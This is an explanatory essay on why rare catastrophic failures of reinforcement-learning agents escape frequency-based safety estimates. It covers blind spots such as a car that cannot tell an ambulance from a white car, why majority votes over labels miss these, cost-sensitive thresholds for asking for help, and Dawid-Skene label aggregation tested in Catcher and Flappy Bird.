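# Rare catastrophic failures in reinforcement learning and why frequency-based safety estimates underrate them

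## Rare catastrophic failures and how safety is usually counted

A rare catastrophic failure in reinforcement learning is a disaster caused by a trained system that behaves acceptably almost all the time. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program to make a sequence of decisions, such as steering a car or keeping a robot on its feet. The program tries actions, receives a score for the results, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that score well, without anyone specifying the right decision for each case. Systems trained this way can become so reliable that a test of ordinary size may contain no catastrophic failures, even though the system can still cause them.

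People usually judge the safety of such a system with a frequency-based estimate, which depends on how often good and bad outcomes occurred. They run the system many times and divide the number of failures by the number of runs, or they collect verdicts on what it does in some situation and accept the more common verdict.

### Agents, policies and episodes

The program that learns is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes their interaction as a loop. The agent keeps an internal state, z, which summarises what it has observed so far. Its policy, π, is a rule that turns that state into an action, a = π(z). The environment responds with a new observation, and the agent updates its state and acts again.

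A reward function assigns a number to each step, and training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected total, E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T]. The designer therefore specifies a goal and leaves the behaviour to training. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that even a simple reward function can produce an intricate strategy, because each action changes the situations that follow. So a designer can seldom predict from the reward function alone what the trained agent will do in a particular situation, and has to run the agent to find out.

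An episode is one complete run of the agent at its task, such as a car journey, a game or a conversation with a chatbot. Its length can vary with what the agent and its surroundings do.

An agent that learns by trial and error makes many errors, and with a real car those can be expensive or dangerous. Developers therefore often train the agent in a simulator and then use the finished policy in the real world. Simulation is fast. One driving agent trained by a team at the AI company DeepMind completed roughly 270,000 episodes in four hours. But a simulator contains only what its builders put into it.

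### Rate, cost and expected harm

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, a 2018 paper by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, treats a catastrophic failure as a yes-or-no event. It studies two kinds of simulated agent. One drives a racing car round randomly generated tracks, and any collision with a wall counts as a catastrophe. The other controls a humanoid body that has to stay standing, and the catastrophe is a fall, registered when the head drops below 0.7 metres. Each episode starts from a random condition (the shape of the track or the pose of the body) and is scored 1 if the failure happens and 0 if it does not, so a car that misses the wall by a centimetre gets the same score as one that never comes near it.

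The failure rate p is the true probability that an episode ends in failure. Uesato and colleagues write it as p = E[c(X, Z)], where X is the starting condition, Z is all the randomness the tester can neither see nor control, and c is the outcome, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Testers can't observe p directly, so they estimate it. The standard method, called vanilla Monte Carlo, is to draw n starting conditions at random, run the agent once from each, and report k/n, where k is the number of failures. The median failure rate was about one in 1,000 episodes among five driving agents and about one in 110,000 among the humanoid agents.

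A failure rate needs a unit. For a car that makes twenty-mile journeys, one failure per million miles is about twenty failures per million journeys.

A failure rate alone also can't settle whether anyone should use the agent. A one-in-a-thousand chance of failure is a nuisance if the agent drops a parcel but intolerable if it kills a passenger. The decision also depends on the severity of a failure, and the simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them: expected harm = failure rate × harm per failure. The European Union's AI Act, as presented on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, similarly defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, though it doesn't require multiplying them.

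Uesato and colleagues give an example of a very low failure rate that is still too high. A hypothetical car company decides that one accident in which its car is at fault would outweigh the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. If a faultless mile provides one unit of benefit, an accident does 100 million units of harm, so expected harm equals benefit at a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per mile, or one accident in 100 million miles. A car that fails ten times as often still drives ten million miles between accidents on average, and practically everyone who rides in it will report that it drives well. But its expected harm is ten units per mile against a benefit of one, so the company would do better not to deploy it.

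The humanoid experiments give little support for the idea that training eliminates rare catastrophic failures by itself, even though a heavy penalty for crashing lowers the average reward of any agent that crashes. Uesato and colleagues took 50 versions of the agent from successive stages of training and ran 160,000 episodes with each. In most reinforcement learning, the average reward climbs fairly steadily during training. The failure rate did not improve as steadily, and simply picking the last version would not have produced a dependable agent. The researchers attribute this to failures being too rare during training for it to reduce them much.

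The scale of use also matters. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million, it will give about a thousand dangerous answers over a billion queries, though hardly any individual user will ever see one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of case, in which a language model (the sort of program behind a chatbot) responds safely throughout a small trial but reveals dangerous information once it is processing billions of requests.

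### The ambulance and the large white car

One reason a reliable agent can fail is a gap in what it can perceive. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018), a study from MIT and Microsoft Research, gives the example of a car that learns to steer, turn and stop in a simulator with no emergency vehicles. On a real road, the car eventually encounters an ambulance and keeps driving when it should pull over.

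The longer journal version, *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020), shows the mechanism more plainly in a picture where the agent interprets an ambulance and a big white car as identical. Matheson (2019), in *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"*, an article for MIT's news service, suggests this could happen if the car lacks the sensors to tell the two apart.

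Driving on is correct beside the white car but wrong beside the ambulance. The agent cannot act differently in the two cases because its policy depends only on its state, which is the same in both. Murphy calls this overlap of different situations in one state perceptual aliasing, and gives the example of an image of a door that could match many places, each of which may call for a different action. In a maze, the agent can sometimes use its earlier observations to work out which door it is looking at. Memory cannot help the car if its input never registers a siren or a flashing light.

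Ramakrishnan and colleagues stress that more practice in the simulator does not help, because the agent cannot learn a distinction that its features leave out. Changing the policy for that state does not solve the problem either, since a car that pulled over and stopped for every large white vehicle would remove one danger but create another. The researchers therefore leave the policy unchanged and try to learn which states it is likely to get wrong, so that the car can ask for help in those states.

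An oracle provides the help and the information for the map. The oracle is a human or a better-equipped system that sees the real situation and can judge the agent's action or demonstrate a better one. It doesn't have to see everything, and might only have different sensors from the agent. For example, one might have a camera, which detects colour, and the other a lidar, a laser scanner that senses three-dimensional shape.

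With an oracle in place, Ramakrishnan and colleagues can define a blind spot exactly. Let w be a real situation and z the agent's state that it gives rise to. Let A(w, a) be the oracle's verdict on action a in situation w, with 0 for acceptable and 1 for unacceptable. Then:

z is a blind spot if there is at least one real situation w that looks to the agent like z and for which A(w, π(z)) = 1.

The definition requires only "at least one" and ignores frequency, so a single ambulance among a million white cars makes the state a blind spot, just as one among ten would. The definition also doesn't specify how bad an action must be. That depends on the oracle's standard of acceptability, which can vary. In the experiments, the oracle accepted an action if its long-run value was within some margin of the best action's value. The strict oracle accepted only the best action, while the lenient one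 accepted most actions and rejected those that were much worse than the best. Under the strict oracle, a state can be a blind spot because the agent does something slightly wasteful there, so whether a blind spot threatens a catastrophe depends on how strict the oracle is.

Failures of this kind are also systematic. The car in the example drives on beside every ambulance it cannot distinguish from a white car, and the failure is rare only because ambulances are rare. Other rare failures have a different origin. The humanoid agents fell from starting poses of the same general kind as those in training, with no feature deliberately withheld, because they had not learned to cope with every pose. A complete list of an agent's blind spots would therefore not cover every way it can fail.

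The ambulance example now has a counterpart on real roads. In July 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sent developers a letter calling on them to deal with a pattern of driverless cars entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* reports that the regulator's head, Jonathan Morrison, listed flashing lights, flares and smoke among the things the cars failed to recognise. The complaint concerns how the cars behave, however their makers trained them. It does not prove that the cars have a blind spot in the formal sense, because a car can fail to respond to flashing lights for reasons other than a missing feature.

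Morrison also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". This is a fair objection, because a large fleet in a city will come across them regularly, even though a single car may go a long way between them.

### Judging a state and judging an agent

Suppose an oracle watches the car and records a label, acceptable or unacceptable, every time a large white vehicle is alongside. The agent can attach each label only to the state it perceives, so labels from white cars and ambulances are grouped together. They seem to contradict each other even if each was correct for the situation that produced it. If the oracle judges the agent's actions directly and correctly, one unacceptable label shows that the state is a blind spot, but no number of acceptable labels can show that it isn't, because the next large white vehicle might be the ambulance.

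A test campaign instead measures how often the agent fails. The tester runs whole episodes and divides the number that ended in catastrophe by the total. The resulting rate describes the agent as a whole under the test conditions. It does not identify the state in which things went wrong, and if no episode ended in catastrophe, it gives no hint of where to look. Labels help to find where the agent is dangerous.

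A hypothetical example shows how much the two answers can differ. Suppose the car has a large white vehicle beside it once every 100 miles, and one in 1,000 of those vehicles is an ambulance on a call. The car then does the wrong thing once every 100,000 miles. If one in 100 of those mistakes ends in an accident, the failure rate from this cause is 10⁻⁷ per mile, ten times the level at which the car company in the earlier example breaks even. Yet an oracle who labelled the state 1,000 times would on average label it "acceptable" 999 times.

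If ambulances were a hundred times scarcer and nothing else changed, the failure rate would drop to 10⁻⁹ per mile, which the company could live with, but the state would still be as much of a blind spot. So an agent with a tolerable failure rate can still have blind spots, and finding one does not by itself show that the agent is too dangerous to use. Deciding whether to put the car on the road requires knowing the failure rate and how bad each failure would be. Fixing the car, or having it call for help at the right time, requires knowing which state is the blind spot.

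In this example, unacceptable labels are rare within a single state. An agent may also have only a few blind spots among many safe states. When one class in a data set, here the dangerous cases, is much rarer than the other, the data set has class imbalance. A program that learns from such data to classify states as safe or dangerous can be right nearly every time by calling every state safe, but it will then miss every dangerous state.

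Both lines of work raise the concern that counting underrates rare failures, but for different reasons. Ramakrishnan and colleagues show that if the more common label decides, a state like the one with the ambulance is marked safe, even though the rare event may be in the data. Uesato and colleagues argue that random testing can miss failures entirely, since they may never occur during the tests, and so let an unsafe agent pass.

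## Why a majority vote marks dangerous states as safe

The case against deciding by the commoner label is a short argument:

1. A state is a blind spot if the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look like it.
2. In a typical blind spot, the bad situations are a minority of those that look alike.
3. A majority vote returns the commoner label.
4. So in a typical blind spot the vote returns "acceptable", and the state goes down as safe.

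The only part of this argument that could be false is the claim that bad situations are a minority. In a hospital's ambulance bay, most large white vehicles are ambulances, so for a car that works there, a vote will usually get the state right. If the car's action is wrong 60% of the time, a vote over 25 labels flags the state with a probability of about 0.85. Voting therefore underrates only the blind spots in which the agent's mistake usually does no harm. These are also the most likely to remain when the agent is put into use, since developers tend to notice an agent that fails most of the time.

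### A state that is bad one time in ten

Matheson describes a car that acts correctly nine times out of ten in situations it treats as a single state. The share of bad cases, q, is therefore 0.1. Suppose an oracle labels the car's action on n occasions drawn at random, and the vote flags the state if more than half of the labels are "unacceptable". The probability that the vote flags the state is the sum of C(n, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k labels out of n.

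With five labels, the vote needs at least three unacceptable ones:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

So the vote misses this blind spot more than 99 times in 100. Collecting more labels makes a miss even more likely. With 25 labels, the probability of a flag drops to about 0.00000016, or one in six million. As labels accumulate, the share of unacceptable ones settles near its true value of 0.1, and the chance that it exceeds one half approaches zero.

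Meanwhile, the evidence of danger gets stronger as labels accumulate. The probability that at least one label is "unacceptable" is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which rises from 0.41 with five labels to 0.93 with 25. With 25 labels, probably two or three are "unacceptable". That fraction is a fair estimate of q, but the majority vote marks the state as safe because the estimate is below one half.

### When a vote is sound

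In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, gave a good mathematical reason to trust majorities. He showed that, under certain conditions, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer by majority vote, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. According to *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there must be one correct answer, each voter must be right more than half the time, and the voters must be independent, so that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Anyone who acts on the result also needs the two possible mistakes to be about equally bad.

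A state either is a blind spot or it isn't, but each label applies to only one real situation, not to the state as a whole. If 24 labels are "acceptable" and one is "unacceptable", the "unacceptable" label isn't necessarily a mistake.

Suppose we treat the labels as votes on the state anyway. In a safe state the right vote is "acceptable", and every correct label is a right vote. In the state that is bad one time in ten, the right vote is "unacceptable", but each label has only a 10% chance of being that. By Condorcet's theorem, adding labels then makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Averaging over all states can hide this, which is why *Jury Theorems* distinguishes a voter's general competence, averaged over all cases, from the voter's competence given particular facts. The version of the theorem that uses the second kind requires a judge to be right more often than not both when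 the defendant is innocent and when the defendant is guilty.

Suppose a tenth of an agent's states are blind spots, each of which turns out badly one time in ten. A single label then matches the truth about its state 91% of the time (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1), so labels are highly accurate on average. But a majority vote over five labels is right only 90.1% of the time, and a vote over 25 only 90.0%. Adding labels makes the vote slightly less accurate because they outvote the occasional label that correctly identifies a blind spot.

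Independence is less of a problem, at least if someone draws the situations at random. It fails if the labels share a cause, such as when they all come from the same quiet road on the same afternoon. Shared errors can remove nearly all the benefit of a vote even when every voter is competent. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges of answers, tested every possible three-member panel drawn from its five best judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, against 89.55% for the best single judge, because the judges made mostly the same mistakes. But the labels in the calculation above were independent and the vote still failed, so more varied labellers would not have helped.

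### The cost of a mistake and the cost of a question

Mistaking a dangerous state for a safe one is also much worse than the reverse, because the car may block an ambulance rather than just bother someone with an unnecessary question.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the general principle that such choices should minimize expected cost, which can mean acting as if the less probable possibility were true. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because the loss from fraud would far outweigh the annoyance to an honest customer.

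For an agent that can ask for help, the rule takes three lines to derive. Let L be the cost of a wrong action, c the cost of asking, and q the probability that the agent's action is wrong on this occasion. If the agent acts, it pays L with probability q, so the expected cost is qL. If it asks, it pays c whatever the vehicle turns out to be, assuming that the oracle gives the right answer. The agent should therefore ask when

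qL > c, or equivalently q > c/L.

If a mistake carries a penalty of 1,000 and a question carries a penalty of 1, the agent should ask whenever the probability of a mistake exceeds a threshold of 0.001. In the state that is bad one time in ten, acting has an expected penalty of 100, compared with 1 for asking. A majority vote in effect uses a threshold of 0.5, which would be right only if the penalty for a question were 500, half the penalty for a mistake.

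*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives the more usual form of the threshold, FP/(FP + FN), where FP is the cost of a false alarm and FN the cost of a missed danger. If the two costs are equal, the threshold is 0.5, the default for ordinary classifiers. With costs of 1 and 1,000, it is 1/1,001, practically the same as before. The tiny difference arises because this formula assigns no cost to a correct alarm, whereas a car that asks for help incurs the cost of asking even when there really is an ambulance. Elkan warns that it is easy to make mistakes when assigning such costs. The cost table for a well-known data set on German loan applicants assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash position after a refusal is the same in both cases.

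A frequency-based estimate can work well with the cost rule once the threshold is right. If the oracle has supplied fewer than 1,000 labels for a state, a single unacceptable one raises the observed share above 0.001, and the agent should ask. If one of 5,000 labels is unacceptable, the observed share is 0.0002, and the agent should carry on.

When a state has no unacceptable labels, the observed share is zero whether there are five labels or 5,000, so an agent that relied on that share alone would never ask about the state. One remedy is Laplace smoothing, which Elkan discusses as a correction for probabilities estimated from few examples. It replaces k/n with (k + 1)/(n + 2), so if every label is acceptable, the estimate falls below 0.001 only after more than 998 labels. This is a very cautious starting point because it treats every value of q as equally likely before any labels come in,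 and an agent that used it would ask a great many questions about safe states.

It's also easy to put the wrong probability into the rule. The model that Ramakrishnan and colleagues train estimates the probability that a state is a blind spot, whereas q is the probability that the action is wrong this time. Someone could be 90% sure that a state is a blind spot without knowing whether the action is wrong there one time in two or one time in a million. The expected loss from acting is the probability that the state is a blind spot, times the share of situations in which the action is wrong if it is one, times L. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that where errors are worse than questions, a developer can move the model's cut-off and accept that the agent will ask more often.

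### Labels that mislead

Every label so far has been correct about the agent's own action. Ramakrishnan and colleagues still count these labels as noisy, because the agent attaches them to a state that covers several situations. This state representation noise, as they call it, makes acceptable labels accumulate on a blind spot. An oracle that judges the action correctly never gives a safe state an unacceptable label, so the noise works in only one direction.

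A different problem arises if the oracle demonstrates the task instead of judging the agent. Demonstrating may well be less work, since a person can drive while the agent watches and doesn't have to check the agent's every move. The agent compares the person's action with the one it would have taken, and records "unacceptable" wherever they differ. But two different actions can both be fine. If the person overtakes a slow van and the agent would have stayed behind it, the agent records a fault where there was none. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this action mismatch noise. It puts "unacceptable" labels on safe states, and it gets worse with a lenient oracle, because the more actions the oracle accepts, the more often the agent's action is acceptable even though it differs from the person's.

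The obvious alternative to voting is to flag a state as soon as it receives one "unacceptable" label. This rule follows from the definition of a blind spot, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues use it for labels that judge the agent's own action. The table gives the probability that each rule flags a state in four hypothetical cases.

| State and source of labels | Vote, 5 labels | Vote, 25 labels | Any bad label, 5 labels | Any bad label, 25 labels | Correct result |
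|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind spot, bad 1 time in 10; oracle judges the action | 0.0086 | 0.00000016 | 0.41 | 0.93 | Flag |
| Blind spot, bad 1 time in 1,000; oracle judges the action | 0.00000001 | practically 0 | 0.005 | 0.025 | Flag |
| Safe state; oracle judges the action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Don't flag |
| Safe state; oracle demonstrates, and picks a different acceptable action 1 time in 10 | 0.0086 | 0.00000016 | 0.41 | 0.93 | Don't flag |

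When the oracle judges the action, the any-bad-label rule is clearly better. It raises no false alarms, and it misses a blind spot only if no bad situation has come up yet. A 95% chance of catching the state that is bad one time in ten requires 29 labels, and the same chance of catching the state that is bad one time in 1,000 requires about 3,000.

When the oracle demonstrates, the rule errs in the opposite direction, and more data makes it worse. The safe state in the last row and the blind spot in the first both have nine acceptable labels and one unacceptable label. No rule can tell them apart using only the counts for one state, without also considering how the labels were produced.

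Ramakrishnan and colleagues saw the practical result in Catcher, a game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit but can't tell good fruit from bad. An agent that learned from a lenient oracle's demonstrations became overly cautious and asked for help wherever its own action would have differed from the oracle's. They also tried having the oracle review each difference and say whether the agent's action would have been acceptable. This removes the false alarms but can't correct the "acceptable" labels that accumulate on a blind spot.

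Even with direct judgements, occasional oracle errors can cause false alarms. If a person wrongly rejects one good action in 100, the any-bad-label rule has a 63% chance of flagging a safe state after 100 labels.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* when they tested a rule of the same form on mathematical proofs. A language model judged each proof 16 times, and the rule rejected the proof if any judgement was negative. They also capped the share of valid proofs that a method could reject, with 10% as the loosest cap. On two of their three collections of proofs, the rule exceeded even that cap with both models tested. On the third, it worked well with one of the models, catching 82.9% of the invalid proofs, the same as a vote with a tuned threshold. The failures are unsurprising, because 16 independent judgements keep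 false alarms below 5% only if each one wrongly rejects a valid proof less than about 0.3% of the time.

Their remedy still treats one real error as enough to reject a proof, but makes it harder for a false one to count. The model proposes specific errors, then checks each of them several times, and the method rejects the proof only if the checks confirm an error serious enough to invalidate it. With false rejections capped at 5%, one of the models caught 70% of the invalid proofs in a set from the Putnam mathematics competition, compared with 38% for the tuned vote. The review step in the driving example serves a similar purpose, since a mismatch prompts a closer look before anyone calls it a mistake.

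A compromise is to require more than one bad label but fewer than half. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 language models judge feedback on faulty programs written by high-school students. Most of the models were too agreeable, accepting over 96% of the valid feedback but recognising less than a quarter of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback, while a veto by any four of the 14 judges caught 30.9% and still let through 95.5% of the valid feedback. More than two thirds of the invalid feedback still got past the veto. Finding that four was the best number also required answers checked by humans, so this kind of compromise still depends on reliable labels.

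A label is not more likely to be right because it is in the minority. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), a study of debates between language models, the models split on 686 of 1,754 questions. The minority was right on 175 of these and wrong on 511, so always siding with it instead of the majority would have lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points. Those models were all answering the same question, whereas the labels in a blind spot can describe different situations. A single "unacceptable" label deserves so much weight there because, by definition, one bad situation is enough, but only if the label is trustworthy.

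### Is almost every state a blind spot?

A serious objection to the definition is that, in a large enough world, almost any state will match at least one situation in which the agent's action is wrong. A road that looks empty may have a child hidden behind a parked van or a hole just over the next rise. If such cases count, the car has a blind spot on almost every street.

Suppose that each state covers 100,000 distinguishable real situations, and that the agent's action has a one in 10,000 chance of being unacceptable in each, independently of the others. The probability that a state contains no bad situation is then 0.9999 to the power of 100,000, or about 0.00005. An agent that is right in 99.99% of situations would therefore have blind spots in about 99.995% of its states. Flagging all of these states would be correct by the definition, but the agent would then ask for help almost all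 the time.

The same difficulty appears in the theory of agents that learn where some mistakes are irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) points out that any action an agent hasn't tried could lead to disaster or to something wonderful, so the agent can't base its choice on the mere possibility of harm. The paper instead lets the agent ask a mentor and assumes that what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones. It proves that, under this and some standard assumptions, the agent can come to perform nearly as well as the mentor while the rate at which it asks falls towards zero. But the ambulance breaks the assumption about similar states, because the mentor's advice about the white car is wrong for it. The proof therefore doesn't cover an agent whose features hide the difference between the two.

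A better reply to the objection is to include the severity and rate of mistakes in the definition. The oracle's standard of acceptability already partly accounts for severity. For the lenient oracle in Catcher, Ramakrishnan and colleagues set the cut-off at the 95th percentile of all possible mistakes, so only the most severe counted. That deals with trivial mistakes, but a grave mistake in one matching situation out of a billion would still make the state a blind spot. When the researchers score their predictions, they give more weight to states that the agent visits often, but this weighting reflects how often the agent meets the state, not how often the matching situation is dangerous.

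A definition that included both would flag state z if

Σ P(w | z) × L(w, π(z)) > c,

where the sum runs over the real situations w that look like z, P(w | z) is the probability that the agent is really in w, and L(w, π(z)) is the cost of its chosen action there. If all the bad situations are equally costly, this reduces to the earlier rule, qL > c. With costs of 1,000 and 1, a car that finds an ambulance behind one in 1,000 large white vehicles is exactly on the threshold. If ambulances were a hundred times scarcer, the expected cost of driving on would be 0.01, and the car should do so without asking.

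The original definition is still useful because it requires no probabilities and gives the same answer wherever the car is. The expected cost can change from one street to the next, and a car that rightly doesn't ask in a quiet suburb might need to ask constantly outside a hospital. For an engineer deciding which sensor to add, "at least one" is therefore a reasonable place to start, with the worst cases first. But an agent that must decide now whether to interrupt someone needs the expected cost, so it has to estimate how often its action is wrong in that state, using labels that may be noisy in both of the ways described above.

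## Estimating how reliable the labels are

How much weight to give a single "unacceptable" label depends on how often blind spots and safe states each produce one. Nobody can count these rates directly, because the agent doesn't know which of its states are blind spots. The problem looks circular, since one would use these same rates to find the blind spots.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate observers' error rates in patient records when nobody has the true answers to check them against. Their method starts with a guess at the answers, works out the error rates that guess implies, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle. It is an application of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general and, in Dawid and Skene's words, "slow but sure" procedure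 for fitting models with unobserved variables.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the same method to find blind spots, but their error rates describe how labels relate to states. A wrong entry in a patient record is the observer's mistake, whereas an "acceptable" label on a blind spot can be correct. They use a single set of rates for all labels.

### The calculation step by step

Suppose the oracle has labelled N states. State i has nᵢ labels, of which bᵢ are "unacceptable" (bad labels, for short), and Pᵢ is the current estimate of the probability that state i is a blind spot.

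1. Start from the label averages: Pᵢ = bᵢ / nᵢ.

2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and estimate the prevalence α, the share q of bad labels in blind spots, and the share s of bad labels in safe states:

 α = Σ Pᵢ / N
 q = Σ Pᵢbᵢ / Σ Pᵢnᵢ
 s = Σ (1 − Pᵢ)bᵢ / Σ (1 − Pᵢ)nᵢ

3. Treat α, q and s as correct, and recompute the probability for each state:

 Pᵢ = αB / (αB + (1 − α)S)

Here B = q^bᵢ × (1 − q)^(nᵢ − bᵢ) is the chance that a blind spot would produce this sequence of labels, and S = s^bᵢ × (1 − s)^(nᵢ − bᵢ) is the chance that a safe state would.

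4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The table of q, s, 1 − q and 1 − s is called the confusion matrix. Step 2 is weighted counting, so a state with a 30% chance of being a blind spot contributes 30% of its labels to the blind-spot row and 70% to the safe row. Step 3 applies Bayes' rule.

For example, suppose four states have ten labels each. Three of the states have no bad labels and the fourth has three, so a majority vote would pass all four states.

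| Round | Prevalence | Bad labels in blind spots | Bad labels in safe states | Probability that the fourth state is a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.057 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.036 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.008 | 0.999 |

Once the fourth state looks slightly more suspicious than the others, its bad labels count more towards the blind-spot row and less towards the safe row. Bad labels then look rarer in safe states, which makes the fourth state look even more suspicious.

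But this calculation doesn't take danger into account. It sorts states into two groups with different shares of bad labels, and because of how it starts, the group with the larger share is named "blind spots". The answer would still be 0.999 if the three bad labels in the fourth state were harmless differences between the agent's driving and a demonstrator's.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues fix s at zero when the oracle judges the agent's own actions, because safe states then never get bad labels. That leaves only the prevalence and q to estimate, but the agent still needs more than one label for at least some states. With one label per state, it can observe only the overall share of bad labels. A share of 2% could mean that a fifth of the states are blind spots that get a bad label one time in ten, or that 2% of the states are blind spots that get one every time.

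### What one bad label is worth

Take a prevalence of 0.2 and a 10% share of bad labels in blind spots, and suppose first that safe states never receive bad labels. After nine acceptable labels, the probability that a state is a blind spot is

0.2 × 0.9⁹ / (0.2 × 0.9⁹ + 0.8) ≈ 0.09.

The nine clean labels reduce the probability that the state is unsafe from its initial 0.2, but not to zero. A single bad label then raises it to 1, because a safe state could not have produced that label. For states with a bad label, the method therefore gives the same result as the any-bad-label rule. For states without one, it gives a graded probability, which is lower after 50 clean labels than after five.

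Now suppose that 2% of the labels in safe states are bad, through harmless differences or slips by the oracle. A state with one bad label in ten has a probability of

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ / (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ + 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹) ≈ 0.37.

With two bad labels in ten, the probability of a blind spot would be 0.76. Each bad label multiplies the odds of a blind spot by 0.1/0.02 = 5, and each acceptable label multiplies them by 0.9/0.98, or about 0.92. So it takes about 19 acceptable labels to cancel one bad one, whereas in a majority vote one is enough.

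Because the 0.37 probability of a blind spot is below one half, choosing the more likely answer would classify the state as safe. That would be a bad decision under the penalties used earlier (1,000 for a mistake and 1 for a question). If the bad labels in blind spots reflect real mistakes, the chance that the agent's action is wrong on this occasion is 0.37 × 0.1 = 0.037, or 37 times the threshold of 0.001. The result also depends heavily on the estimated prevalence of blind spots. At a prevalence of 0.02 instead of 0.2, the same ten labels give a probability of only 0.045, although the 0.0045 chance of a mistake would still justify a question.

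Even the state with nine clean labels is above the threshold in the first example, since 0.09 × 0.1 is about 0.009. The agent could stop asking there after 31 clean labels, whereas Laplace smoothing, applied to one state at a time, required more than 998. Pooling reduces the number because it uses data from the other states to estimate what labels a blind spot usually gets, and 31 clean labels would be unusual for one.

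This method only works if blind spots resemble each other, because it assigns the same q to all of them. A blind spot that goes wrong one time in 100 has a 73% chance of producing 31 clean labels in a row, and acting there is ten times as bad as asking. The rarer the bad situation is within a state, the more the state looks like a safe one, so the method underestimates the probability that it is a blind spot and lets the agent act.

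### The experiments in Catcher and Flappy Bird

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method in 2018 on two simple video games. For each game, they trained an agent on the ordinary version and then put it into an altered version that stood in for the real world.

In the ordinary game of Catcher, fruit falls from the top of the screen, and the agent scores more the closer its paddle is to the fruit. In the altered game, the left half of the screen is unchanged, but some of the fruit in the right half is bad. The agent does better to move away from bad fruit, and it loses 100 points for being directly underneath. The agent's state contains only the paddle's position and the fruit's two coordinates, so it can't tell good fruit from bad and chases both.

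In Flappy Bird, the agent steers a bird through gaps between pipes, and training rewards it for flying high and then swooping down. In the altered game, some pipes are copper, but the agent can't see which ones. Copper pipes close to the ground can bring heavy wind, so the bird should approach them low. A high approach carries a 100-point penalty, ten times the penalty for a crash in the ordinary game.

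A program served as the oracle, so the labels had none of the mistakes and delays of human labelling. To create it, the researchers trained another agent with a full view of the altered game and measured how far each possible action fell short of the best one. The strict oracle accepted only the best action, while the lenient one accepted any action whose shortfall was below the 95th percentile in Catcher or the 70th in Flappy Bird.

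The researchers compared Dawid-Skene with two simpler approaches. One took a majority vote for each state, and the other skipped aggregation and gave every raw label to the classifier that later predicts blind spots. Every later step was the same for all three. The researchers focused on labels with action mismatch noise, which come from comparing the agent's action with the oracle's. They scored the results by F1, averaged over 25 runs. F1 combines the share of flagged states that are blind spots with the share of blind spots that get flagged. It is 1 for a perfect method and 0 for one that calls every state safe.

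When the labels came from randomly chosen situations, Dawid-Skene did much better than voting or using the raw labels, whether the oracle was strict or lenient. Voting labeled most states safe, as expected, and the raw labels did poorly because they gave a bad estimate of the prevalence. Dawid-Skene also did best when a strict oracle demonstrated the game from start to finish, though all the scores were lower.

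With demonstrations from a lenient oracle, Dawid-Skene only tied with the vote, though it still beat the raw labels comfortably. Both methods performed poorly with these demonstrations. In Catcher, Dawid-Skene's F1 was about 0.21, compared with 0.84 with random situations. Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute this to the many harmless mismatches with a lenient oracle, which an unsupervised method, one that never sees a true answer, can't fully correct for. The results in Flappy Bird were similar.

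The experiments give good support for modelling label errors instead of voting when the labels cover the situations evenly. They give much less support when the agent watches a person do the task, which is the case that matters most in practice.

### Why perfect demonstrators made it worse

In the later journal version, Ramakrishnan and colleagues replaced the perfect demonstrator in Catcher with one that picked at random among the acceptable actions. The accuracy of Dawid-Skene in sorting safe states from blind spots rose from 0.477 to 0.929, even though the change should have made the job harder by adding harmless disagreements between the agent and the demonstrator. The lower figure is slightly worse than a coin toss, and it came from 50,000 labels, so a shortage of data doesn't explain it.

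This happened because the labels form three groups and the method has only two classes. On the left of the screen, the altered game is identical to the one the agent trained on, so the agent and a perfect demonstrator always do the same thing and there are no bad labels. In some safe states on the right, the agent's action is acceptable but not the best, and the demonstrator sometimes does something else, so these states get a mixture of good and bad labels. The blind spots also get a mixture. The method separated the states with no disagreements from all the others, and so grouped many safe states with the blind spots.

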